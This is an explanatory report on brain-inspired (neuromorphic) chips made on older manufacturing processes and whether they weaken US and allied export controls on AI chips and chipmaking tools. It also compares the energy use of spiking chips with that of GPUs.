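# Brain-inspired chips on older manufacturing processes and the reach of chip supply-chain controls

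## Process nodes, chokepoints and brain-inspired chips

A brain-inspired chip, also called a neuromorphic chip, is a processor that borrows part of its organisation from the brain. Some compute with spikes, which are brief pulses sent between units that otherwise stay idle. Others do arithmetic where the data is stored, and a few do both. Research groups and companies have built many of them on manufacturing processes that the makers of the best-known AI chips stopped using years ago.

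In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on their own equipment. These controls rely on the fact that very few factories ("fabs") make the most powerful AI chips, and those fabs depend on tools from very few makers. If a processor of a different design could do the same work on an older process, controls on those few firms would be less effective. Whether one can depends partly on what older processes lack.

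### Process nodes and transistors

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The number once gave the size of a feature on the chip, but it no longer matches any measured feature. On a 3 nm process, the smallest parts of a transistor are about 5 nm wide. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the number to the labels 4G and 5G for mobile networks. Newer nodes fit more transistors into a given area. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads the market in making chips for other companies, could fit an estimated 216 million on a square millimetre with the most advanced process of late 2023.

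A transistor is a switch that uses the voltage on its gate to let current through or block it. In a planar transistor, the current's path lies flat in the surface of the silicon, with the gate on top. As planar transistors shrank, the gate controlled the current beneath it less well. Non-planar transistors called FinFETs address this by raising the path into a thin fin that the gate wraps around. Intel introduced them at 22 nm and other manufacturers at 16 or 14 nm. A later design, which Samsung introduced at 3 nm, puts the gate on all sides of the path. Non-planar transistors are substantially harder to make, and some export rules refer to them explicitly, so whether a chip's transistors are planar can affect which rules apply to it.

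A newer node gives the designer more transistors, each of which takes less energy to switch. Design changes, however, have improved AI chips more than shrinkage has, according to two estimates. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has estimated that over a decade physical shrinkage made its chips 2.5 times better at running AI models, while design changes made them 400 times better. Much of the 400-fold gain comes from doing arithmetic on less precise numbers. Grunewald and Phenicie also report a rougher estimate that holds precision fixed at 16 bits and attributes a 4.9-fold gain to shrinkage and a 7.2-fold gain to design. These estimates give some hope for chips made on older processes, but the two effects are hard to separate, because many design improvements use the extra transistors that shrinkage supplied, and a designer working at 28 nm does not have those transistors.

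### Dry DUV, immersion DUV and EUV

Fabs print circuits by photolithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, wash away part of the film and etch the material that this exposes. Then they do it again for the next layer. How fine a pattern the light can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

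CD is the size of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm. In dry machines, the light reaches the wafer through air, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists a dry 193 nm machine for volume production at a resolution of 65 nm. Immersion machines use the same 193 nm light but put water between the lens and the wafer, which makes the lens behave like a larger one. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the best immersion machines reach an NA of 1.35. Graphien, the pseudonym of a chip-industry veteran, writes in *Litho World & Commerce* that the lowest usable k1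 on such a machine is 0.27. With these values, the formula gives a limit of about 38 nm for a single exposure.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nm, less than a tenth of the DUV wavelength. Their optics collect less light, with an NA of 0.55 on the newest models, but the shorter wavelength more than compensates, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 8 nm. The light is hard to produce. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how one laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of molten tin and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light, a process repeated 50,000 times a second. ASML and its partners needed about three decades and billions of dollars to develop the technology.

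Before EUV was ready, fabs used multipatterning to go below the 38 nm limit. In this method, a fab splits the pattern of one layer across two or more masks, each with lines far enough apart for 193 nm light to resolve. It then prints the masks one after another so that the later lines fall into the gaps between the earlier ones. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, attribute the need for these extra masks and passes to a wavelength much longer than the features it has to print. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way on immersion machines. A handful of critical layers took three to four passes each, which Graphien calls the highest number anyone had attempted with such machines.

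The extra passes cost money in several ways. Each one takes scanner time and must land within a few nanometres of the pattern already on the wafer. Measuring the misplacement, called overlay error, takes more machine time, and when the error is too large the fab strips off the film and prints again. A fab that had to redo 30% of its exposures would need 30% more scanners for the same output. Each added step can also introduce defects, which lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Yield can vary greatly even between firms at the same node. Samsung's initial yield at 3 nm was reportedly 10 to 20%, compared with 60 to 80% for TSMC.

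EUV mainly makes production more economical at some nodes, but is closer to a necessity at others. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reached volume production on a 7 nm process in 2023 without any EUV machines, five years after TSMC. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, acknowledges in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that multipatterning cuts yields dramatically and makes production slower and more expensive. Grunewald and Phenicie think volume production at 5 nm is possible without EUV, but at a substantially lower yield, and they regard EUV as crucial below 5 nm.

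DUV machines print mature chips and still print most layers of leading-edge ones. TSMC's 3 nm process uses EUV on only a few critical layers and DUV immersion for most of the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025.

### Three tiers, and two lines between them

For comparing chips it is enough to sort the nodes into three tiers.

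| Tier | Nodes | Transistors | Finest lithography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mature | about 22 nm and larger | planar | dry or immersion DUV |
| Intermediate | 16 nm to about 7 nm | non-planar | immersion DUV with multipatterning |
| Leading edge | the newest processes | non-planar | EUV at the main foundries |

These groupings are slightly imprecise. Intel's 22 nm process already used fin-shaped transistors, so by transistor type it belongs with the intermediate nodes. The 7 nm node exists both with and without EUV, because manufacturers adopted EUV for it after the first chips had shipped.

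Chips made without EUV lithography can still fall under the controls. Chipmakers typically use EUV at 7 nm and below, but the US equipment rules, as revised in October 2023, treat a logic chip as advanced if it has non-planar transistors or is made at a node of 16 nm or smaller. To restrict production at these older nodes, the rules had to cover some immersion DUV machines as well as EUV machines.

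A brain-inspired chip on a 12 nm process can be made without an EUV machine, but the equipment rules set out to restrict that process. A 28 nm chip with flat transistors also needs no EUV machine, and its process is not one those rules target, although finished chips face a separate performance test. A good result at 12 nm is therefore evidence that a design can do without EUV, but not that a mature fab would be enough.

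### The chokepoint argument

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why AI chips have several. In 2020 TSMC held roughly 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nm and below, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC relies on EUV machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia's share of the design of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors behind most large AI models) was above 90%. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so new suppliers cannot appear quickly. Governments can count, trace or withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy once they are public. A few governments can therefore influence who gets large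 amounts of computing power if a handful of firms cooperate.

Sastry and colleagues add that the concentration could change over time. One way is for another country to copy the EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype, though CNAS notes that it would reportedly not be commercially viable before 2030 and that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. Another is that, with brain-inspired chips, good AI hardware might no longer need these scarce machines.

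How much brain-inspired chips made on older processes would weaken the controls depends on who supplies those processes, and they have more suppliers than the most advanced ones. Nikon makes both dry and immersion DUV machines, and Canon makes the simpler dry ones. China has its own foundries at these older nodes. Hua Hong, its second-largest, reported revenue in early 2023 only from processes at 55 nm and above. SMEE, a Chinese toolmaker, was planning at the time to deliver a DUV machine capable of 28 nm production. But China still relies heavily on ASML. According to CNAS, Chinese entities bought 70% of the immersion systems ASML sold in 2024, so they could get the machines easily, but the machines need regular maintenance that only ASML can provide.

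Memory is a chokepoint too. Most AI accelerators use stacks of high bandwidth memory (HBM) placed beside the chip. HBM is a scarce, fast form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead in DRAM. A processor made on an older process that kept all its data on the chip would need neither HBM nor an advanced fab.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

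A neural network's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Training adjusts those weights using large amounts of data, and it takes more computation than any other part of developing a model. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce an answer.

An ordinary processor stores a neural network's weights in memory and does the arithmetic elsewhere, so it has to move the weights before each calculation. Sending a bit along a wire takes ½CV² of energy to charge the wire, where V is the voltage and C the capacitance. Capacitance grows with the length of the wire, and long wires also need repeaters and drivers, so the energy can rise faster than the distance. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, put the typical distance from processor to main memory at about a centimetre and the shortest feasible distance on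 a chip at about a micrometre, a ratio of ten thousand.

They also collect published measurements, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). At 45 nm, a 32-bit floating-point operation took 3.7 pJ. At 7 nm it took 1.31 pJ. Fetching 64 bits from ordinary off-chip DRAM took about 1,300 pJ in both cases. HBM brings the fetch down to between 250 and 450 pJ, still some 190 to 340 times the cost of the operation at 7 nm. (A 64-bit fetch delivers two 32-bit numbers, so per number the ratio is half that.)

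These figures are the main physical reason to take older nodes seriously. Moving from 45 nm to 7 nm saved less than 3 pJ per operation, while avoiding one DRAM access saves hundreds. A 45 nm chip that kept all its data in on-chip memory could therefore use less energy than a 7 nm chip that fetched a new number from DRAM for every operation.

Real processors fetch a number once and use it many times. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites measurements on a 65 nm process in which one DRAM access used as much energy as about 200 multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of a neural network). One access to SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself, used as much as about 6. If each DRAM access serves more than 200 operations, arithmetic uses more energy than DRAM access, and the older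 node's less efficient arithmetic becomes a real disadvantage. The amount of reuse depends on the job. A server that answers many users at once can apply each weight it fetches to all their requests. A device that generates text for one person uses each weight once per word fragment, then has to fetch it again. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the speed limit on such devices to the same gap between memory and arithmetic. Chips that keep memory and arithmetic together are therefore most useful for generating text for a single user.

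Such savings have also shrunk in practice. Lee and Bruck (Lee works at SK Hynix, which sells memory) derive a gain of more than 30 times from putting computation next to data in a typical modern system. UPMEM, which builds small processors into DRAM chips, claimed 20 times better power efficiency on 64-bit operations. A later evaluation of UPMEM's hardware, which Lee and Bruck also cite, found energy savings of 11 to 20% on some database operations and a 58% increase in energy use on others. Shorter wires do save energy, but wires account for only part of a whole system's energy use.

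### Three families of chip

Designers have found several ways to shorten the trip between memory and arithmetic. The resulting chips fall into three families.

**Digital spiking and near-memory chips** use ordinary transistors and binary numbers. The designer divides the chip into many small cores and gives each its own block of memory, so weights travel a very short distance. In a spiking chip, a unit works only when a pulse arrives, which saves energy when most units are idle. A near-memory chip has the same layout but runs conventional, non-spiking neural networks. Because both kinds of chip are digital, their arithmetic is as exact as a GPU's at the same precision.

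**Analog in-memory chips** multiply and add inside the memory array that stores the weights, so they do not need to read the weights out. They compute with electrical currents instead of binary digits, and because currents are noisy, the results are approximate. Converters that translate between currents and digital numbers also use chip area and energy.

**Memristor-based chips** use memristors, two-terminal devices whose conductance the chip can set and which keep that setting without power. The main kinds are resistive memory, which typically forms and breaks a conducting path through a thin insulating film, and phase-change memory, which switches a material between a crystalline and a glassy state. Designers usually arrange memristors in a crossbar, a grid of wires with one device at each crossing. The crossbar multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step.

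The families overlap because their names refer to different features. "Spiking" describes how the units communicate, "analog in-memory" how the chip does its arithmetic, and "memristor" what holds the weights. Most memristor crossbars compute in analog, but analog in-memory chips can also use flash memory or SRAM, and a memristor can serve as digital storage next to a digital core. Some experimental chips combine spikes, analog arithmetic and memristors. A claim about "neuromorphic hardware" therefore can't be assessed until it is clear which kind of chip it covers. The energy use of a digital spiking chip can't be used to predict the accuracy of a memristor array, and a fab that can make the digital chip with its standard steps may lack both the materials and the experience to add memristors.

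## Three views of what older-node chips mean for supply-chain controls

Writers on chips and export controls hold three views of what capable processors made on older nodes would mean for those controls. Some conclude that the controls have a real gap, because a better design can make a chip capable without the restricted machines. Others expect chips made on the most advanced nodes to keep their advantage whatever designs appear. A third group, mostly at Washington think tanks, thinks the chokepoint moves from EUV machines to the older machines that older-node chips still need.

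Few of these writers discuss brain-inspired chips. The claim that such chips escape the controls comes mainly from the technology press and Chinese developers. The government agencies and think tanks argue about conventional AI chips, so applying their arguments to spiking, analog or memristor chips requires at least one premise they have not defended.

### The gap is real

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

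1. Brain-inspired chips owe their advantage to their architecture and devices, which cut the movement of data and leave idle units switched off.
2. Fabs can make these architectures and devices on older processes, without EUV lithography.
3. China has fabs at those nodes and researchers who can design the chips.
4. The controls work by denying China the finest lithography and the chips that depend on it.

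Conclusion: the controls do not deny China the advantage.

Dallin Grimm's Tom's Hardware article, *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans*, gives a shorter version of this view. Grimm describes neuromorphic computing and optoelectronic computing, which moves data within a chip as light, as ways to improve chips without moving to smaller nodes. He infers that current regulations cover neither, and he thinks banning tool exports will be useless against them unless the United States patents the technologies first. His evidence is a count of research papers, and he gives no measurements of such chips.

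According to *The state of global chip research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, researchers published about 475,000 articles on chip design and fabrication between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 34% had authors at Chinese institutions, 18% at European ones and 15% at American ones. China's lead was larger among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, where its share was 50%, compared with 22% for the United States and 17% for Europe.

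China has that larger lead mostly because it published more articles. Asia Times reports a total of 160,852 Chinese articles and 71,688 American ones, so about 15% of each country's articles were among the most-cited 10%. American articles averaged slightly more citations, 17.6 against 14.8.

Grimm also writes that neuromorphic and optoelectronic computing take up "the lion's share" of modern Chinese research, but ETO's figures don't show this because they cover articles on every kind of chip. A companion ETO post, *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research*, does mention neuromorphic computing. It uses a map of nearly 86,000 clusters of articles that often cite one another. An ETO analyst selected the 517 clusters with at least 1,000 new articles in five years and an unusually high proportion of recent work, and 28 of these contained a lot of chip research. Many of the 28 concern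 "post-Moore's law" semiconductors, meaning ways to improve chips once transistors can't shrink any further, and neuromorphic computing is one of the themes.

That post covers research worldwide without a breakdown by country. ETO found that China leads in chip research as a whole and that neuromorphic computing is a large and growing field, but neither post shows that China leads in neuromorphic computing. Such a lead is plausible, because The Star's *Chinese universities are dominating global research on chips, US report says* (2025) places the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences on ETO's top-ten list for the research area that includes neuromorphic computing.

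Papers are an uncertain guide to what a country can manufacture. ETO leaves out patents and companies' internal research, although companies do much of the work in this field. It also leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which probably lowers China's total. Zachary Arnold of ETO told *Nature* that he found it hard to imagine so much research having no effect on China's technology and, eventually, its manufacturing. The argument holds only if he is right about manufacturing, because a good published result on a memristor array does not mean that a fab can make the arrays by the million.

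The Chinese developer Anatrix says that fabs can make its AX100 analog chip on mature processes, according to the state-run Global Times. The most ambitious claim for older processes, about a chip that is not brain-inspired, comes from Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs the chip-design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. In a November 2025 speech, which Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* translates in full, he said that Chinese 14 nm logic combined with Chinese 18 nm DRAM could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs.

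Wei's design stacks the logic and the memory and joins them by hybrid bonding, which replaces the usual solder bumps with direct copper connections less than 10 micrometres apart. Because the connections are short and can be very numerous, the processor gets data faster and uses less energy on each fetch. Brain-inspired chips aim for the same energy saving, but Wei's processor is conventional and digital, uses no spikes, and fetches its data from ordinary DRAM. He claimed that a computing centre built this way to perform 10²¹ operations per second would use 85% less energy than a conventional one and cost 57% as much.

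The available figures do not support the comparison with 4 nm chips. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025) cites a Chinese press report that the design reaches 120 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) and 2 TFLOPS per watt, which Wei said was better than Nvidia's A100. TrendForce points out that the A100 reaches up to 312 TFLOPS. A chip with Wei's figures would draw only 60 watts, so he may have meant that it does more work per watt. Even then, the A100 is a 7 nm GPU from 2020, and beating it would not make a chip equal to Nvidia's 4 nm products. Wei's computing centre would need more than 8 million chips at 120 TFLOPS each, and they would draw about 500 megawatts before cooling.

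Wei's proposal is also weak evidence about mature fabs. Chris McGuire (2025) notes in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that the US definition of an advanced chip covers DRAM at an 18 nm half-pitch or finer as well as logic like Wei's. (The half-pitch is half the distance between repeated lines in the memory array.) If Wei's 18 nm is also a half-pitch, both the logic and the memory in his chip need processes that the United States is trying to deny to China. His design could help China do without EUV, but making it would still require fabs that the equipment controls target.

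Some Chinese commentators are more cautious. In September 2026 Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Global Times that computing-in-memory was an important direction for the country. But he added that an innovative architecture "alone is not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up."

### The leading edge keeps its advantage

The opposing case accepts that architecture matters, and holds that the countries with the best fabs can use the new architectures too.

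1. Frontier AI models need very large amounts of computation, and better models need more.
2. The better transistors of a newer process help every architecture.
3. An architecture that works well on an older node will therefore work better on a newer one.
4. China cannot make leading-edge chips in quantity without US and allied technology.

Conclusion: the countries with leading-edge fabs stay ahead in frontier AI, even if brain-inspired chips succeed.

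The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US Commerce Department's export controls. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it writes that frontier AI could help China design weapons of mass destruction, build autonomous weapons and plan military operations. It considers advanced chips necessary for developing such AI because of the processing power required. It also says that exceeding its performance thresholds is "extremely challenging" without American technology, software and tools.

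Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable AI models doubled about every 5.6 months between 2010 and early 2023. Developers kept paying for more because a model's error tends to fall as training computation grows. This relationship, known as a scaling law, follows a power law, so each further cut of a given percentage in the error requires multiplying the computation by the same factor again. A one-time improvement in hardware therefore offsets only a limited period of growth. If brain-inspired chips made training ten times more efficient, the gain would equal a little over three doublings, or about 19 months of growth at the 2010–2023 rate. After that, a developer with older fabs would again need more chips or better ones.

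Extending the case made by the Bureau and by Sastry and colleagues to brain-inspired chips assumes that newer transistors help every architecture, which neither source argues. This assumption is safer for some designs than for others. Digital spiking chips consist of ordinary transistors, so they should benefit from a newer process much as a GPU does. A memristor array stores weights in memristors rather than transistors, and shrinking the surrounding transistors does not make the memristors' conductance more precise. A memristor chip might then gain less from a leading-edge process than a GPU would, which would narrow the advantage of having a leading-edge fab.

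How much the conclusion matters depends on what the controls are for. If the purpose is to keep a lead, it is enough that American designers can build any successful architecture on a better process. McGuire quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, saying in 2022 that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. But the Bureau also wants to keep China from particular capabilities, such as AI that helps to design weapons. The argument that the leading edge keeps its advantage does not cover the case where a country reaches a dangerous capability on 28 nm chips while its rivals have better ones.

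The premise about very large amounts of computation also fits training better than use. Sastry and colleagues note that running one copy of a finished model takes far less computation than training it and perhaps needs only a few dozen chips. They expect governance through chips to work poorly against small deployments, especially when anyone can download the weights. Keeping memory and arithmetic together also saves the most energy when a model generates text for a single user. So brain-inspired chips may first become competitive at work that the controls already do little to restrict.

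In total, though, inference takes a lot of computation. Nvidia once estimated that it made up 80 to 90% of machine-learning computation, and Amazon's cloud business put its own figure at 90%. Popular models need thousands of chips in data centres to serve their users. If older-node chips did some of this work, a country with few advanced GPUs could reserve them for training. That would help it develop frontier AI even if no brain-inspired chip ever trained a large model.

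Lower energy use could weaken another part of the case for governing computation. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can find large AI clusters because of their size and power use. One cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. If a brain-inspired cluster could do the same work on a tenth of the power, it would be harder to identify from its electricity supply. Sastry and colleagues list hardware progress among the limits of their approach and recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control.

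A country behind the leading edge can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CNAS, writing about conventional chips, argues that China could close part of the gap by deploying less advanced chips at scale, and that the extra energy is a smaller problem for China because it is building new energy sources ten times faster than the United States. In November 2025, McGuire put China's best AI chip at 20% of the processing power of the best American one, and public plans from Huawei and Nvidia implied a fall to 4% by the end of 2027. China would need five of its own chips to match one Nvidia chip at the first ratio and 25 at the second. Huawei has since brought its next processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to the Global Times, but that processor was already due before the end of 2027.

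The number of mature-node brain-inspired chips needed to replace one GPU depends on the task. A design that needed 100 chips to replace a GPU in training might need only a few in inference. Whether China could compensate by making more chips then depends on how many its older fabs can produce and who supplies those fabs.

### The chokepoint moves

The authors who focus on chipmaking tools start with that dependence on suppliers.

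1. Fabs at older nodes still run on machines that a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms make and service.
2. Chinese fabs already use immersion DUV machines to make conventional AI chips at 7 nm.
3. Fabs would need many of the same machines to make brain-inspired chips on older nodes.

The supplier countries therefore still hold a chokepoint at older nodes, and the more urgent task is to control the DUV machines that make conventional AI chips.

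McGuire, CNAS and *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, argue for versions of this view. All three call for tighter controls on DUV machines and on the servicing of machines already in China. They discuss conventional chips, so the premise about brain-inspired chips is again an extension of their arguments.

McGuire makes the fullest case that China depends on foreign chipmaking tools. Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market for this equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of the Chinese market. He estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably produce nothing finer than 90 nm, a node that first reached the market in 2004. Lithography is one of several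 obstacles, because a fab also needs machines to etch the silicon, deposit thin films, implant ions and inspect the result.

The 90 nm estimate separates brain-inspired designs that depend on foreign tools from those that might not. In McGuire's account, a spiking chip at 28 nm needs finer tools than China could supply by itself. A chip that performed well at 90 nm or larger would need none of the foreign machines, so the tools would not become a new chokepoint. Wei describes the supply chain for his 14 nm design as fully home-grown, which seems to contradict McGuire. Both can be right if Wei means that Chinese fabs would make the chip and McGuire is asking who made the fabs' machines.

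Fedasiuk and Torres regard immersion DUV as urgent because of the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese buyers probably received from ASML in 2024. Each can expose up to 2.4 million wafers a year. A 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV machine has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. They therefore estimate that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers.

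That figure assumes the machines hardly ever stop. At about 100 exposures per wafer, 90 machines running without a break would finish about 2 million wafers a year if they printed every layer. Leaving the coarser layers to simpler machines would raise the number, and maintenance would lower it. Either way, the capacity is much more than Huawei needs for its target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, since one wafer holds dozens of them. The fabs would still lose many chips to defects. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's more demanding 5 nm process has costs 40 to 50% above TSMC's and yields as low as 20%.

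If printing capacity is that large, something else may limit China's output of AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and packaging as the other two bottlenecks. Although they do not consider brain-inspired chips that store all their own weights, their analysis gives some support to those who think the gap is real, because such a chip would need no high-bandwidth memory and could use simpler packaging.

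Controls on the sale of older machines have less effect when the buyer already owns many of them. McGuire reports that China made 34% of the world's mature chips (28 nm and larger) in 2023 and expects its share to reach 47% by 2027. Almost 60% of the mature fabs that started production between 2023 and 2025 were in China. A ban on new sales would leave those fabs running, so supplier countries would have to withhold service and parts to disrupt them. CNAS cites an industry expert who says ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months, and estimates that China's immersion machines would degrade significantly within a year without it. The estimate does not cover the simpler dry machines, which are enough for many mature processes.

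China may also replace some of the foreign machines. SMIC is testing an immersion machine from the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng, which CNAS expects to take years to become commercially viable. Fedasiuk and Torres say the machine was designed for 28 nm chips and that SMIC is trying to use it for 7 nm chips by multipatterning. For brain-inspired chips, its performance at 28 nm could matter more. If it worked reliably at 28 nm but failed at 7 nm, it would do little for conventional AI chips, but every design that needs nothing finer than 28 nm could be made with one fewer foreign supplier.

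Conventional chips seem the larger concern for now. SMIC already sells 7 nm chips, and Huawei has customers and software for its AI processors. No writer who thinks the gap is real cites a brain-inspired chip in comparable use for large models. If brain-inspired chips improve, they could become the larger concern, depending on what they need from a fab.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points.

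1. Speed and energy: those who think the gap is real need brain-inspired chips on older nodes to come close to leading-edge GPUs on useful work. Measurements against an old GPU, or on a small task that suits the chip, would not be enough.
2. Accuracy: analog and memristor chips save energy by computing approximately. If a large model gives noticeably worse answers on them, the saving is worth much less, and a finer process for the surrounding transistors may not fix the problem.
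3. Silicon area: a chip that avoids HBM has to hold the model's weights itself, and an older node fits fewer transistors on each square millimetre. The number of wafers a large model needs decides whether China could make up for weaker chips by making more of them.
4. Manufacturing: the chokepoint moves to older tools only if the chips need tools that China cannot make. That depends on the node, and for memristors also on materials and steps that an ordinary fab may lack.
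5. Legal scope: Grimm assumes that neuromorphic chips fall outside the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security favours the process node as a test partly because a foundry can verify it immediately, and that test treats a 28 nm planar chip differently from Wei's 14 nm design, however fast either one is.

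## How digital and spiking chips on older nodes compare with GPUs

Digital brain-inspired chips are the easiest to compare with GPUs, because their arithmetic is equally exact. Two of them, IBM's NorthPole and Intel's Loihi 2, have run language models in published comparisons with GPUs. Neither chip is made on a mature node, and only Loihi 2 was designed to compute with spikes.

### How an event-driven chip saves energy

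Engineers call spiking chips event-driven, because each pulse sets off a short chain of work:

1. A unit fires, and its core sends out a small packet that identifies the unit.
2. The packet travels to every core that holds units connected to the sender.
3. Each receiving core fetches the sender's weights from its own memory, one per connection.
4. It adds each weight to the running total of the unit at the other end. A pulse has no size, so there is nothing to multiply.
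5. A unit whose total passes a threshold fires in turn and resets. The other units send nothing.

A silent unit therefore causes no packet, fetch or addition. GPUs can't easily skip silent units. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU's threads run in lockstep and its memory delivers data in contiguous blocks, so it gains little from skipping zeros scattered at random.

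A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a weight for every pair has a million weights. An ordinary chip performs a million multiply-accumulates each time it runs the layer. If 5% of the inputs fire in a step, an event-driven chip fetches the weights of those 50 inputs and performs 50,000 additions, a twentyfold reduction in operations. At 50% activity it performs 500,000, only a twofold reduction. The reduction factor is one divided by the share of inputs that are active.

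A spiking network usually needs several steps for one answer, because a single pulse carries so little information, and each step adds operations. Memory matters even more. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing spiking versions of the transformer (the network design behind most language models), assumes 4.6 pJ for a multiply-accumulate, 0.9 pJ for an addition and 3.12 pJ for each bit read from a 16 MB cache. Applied to the layer above, with 8-bit weights and four steps per answer, those values give:

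| Layer | Operations per step | Operations per answer | Energy per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, one pass | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 30 µJ |
| Spiking, 5% active | 50,000 | 200,000 | 5 µJ |
| Spiking, 50% active | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 52 µJ |

The spiking layer uses about a sixth as much energy as the ordinary layer at 5% activity, the same amount at about 29%, and more at 50%. Replacing multiplications with additions saves less than 4 pJ per operation, while fetching each weight takes 25 pJ, so the replacement hardly affects the result. The example is crude because a real spiking chip reads from smaller memories closer to the arithmetic, and an ordinary chip often reuses the weights it fetches.

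Published analyses put the break-even point at a similar level or lower. *Sustainable AI* (2025) finds that spiking networks use less energy below about 0.4 spikes per synapse (a weighted connection), which over four steps means activity below 10%. *STEP* reports that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy on arithmetic than a quantized one (which stores its numbers in few bits), but more once memory access was included. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) is more favourable to spiking networks. Under one setting of its cost model, they used 13 to 41% less energy than equivalent quantized networks across 12 versions of an image-recognition network.

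These gains are far below the thousandfold savings that *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites from earlier work. The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference. According to *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023), a spiking network run for T steps is comparable to an ordinary network with T-bit values. By that measure, a fair comparison for a four-step spiking network is a 4-bit network. Using a 32-bit network instead counts savings from lower precision as savings from spiking.

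Small tasks can also exaggerate the energy gap. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) cites 0.0025 millijoules (mJ) for Loihi 2 to classify one handwritten digit and 10 to 30 mJ for GPUs. The GPU figure is at least 4,000 times the Loihi 2 figure, but classifying one digit occupies a tiny part of a GPU, so most of its energy probably goes on keeping the rest of the chip running.

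### The nodes these chips use

The table covers the best-known digital and spiking chips and BrainScaleS-2, a mixed-signal chip that models neurons with analog circuits and sends spikes digitally. NorthPole's foundry, node and size come from *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025). The foundries and nodes for the other chips are the commonly reported ones, and anyone relying on a particular row should confirm it with the maker.

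| Chip | Maker | Foundry | Node | Tier | Size of one chip | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpiNNaker | University of Manchester | UMC | 130 nm | mature | 18 processor cores | research |
| SpiNNaker2 | TU Dresden and Manchester | GlobalFoundries | 22 nm | mature | 152 processor cores | commercial, through SpiNNcloud |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Heidelberg University | TSMC | 65 nm | mature | 512 analog neurons | research |
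| TrueNorth | IBM | Samsung | 28 nm | mature | 1 million neurons | research, succeeded by NorthPole |
| Tianjic | Tsinghua University | UMC | 28 nm | mature | about 40,000 neurons | research |
| Darwin3 | Zhejiang University | uncertain | 22 nm | mature | up to 2.35 million neurons | research |
| Akida (AKD1000) | BrainChip | TSMC | 28 nm | mature | 80 processing units | commercial |
| Loihi | Intel | Intel | 14 nm | intermediate | about 131,000 neurons | research, succeeded by Loihi 2 |
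| Loihi 2 | Intel | Intel | Intel 4 | leading edge | up to about 1 million neurons | research |
| NorthPole | IBM | GlobalFoundries | 12 nm | intermediate | 256 cores, 22 billion transistors, 800 mm² | research prototype |

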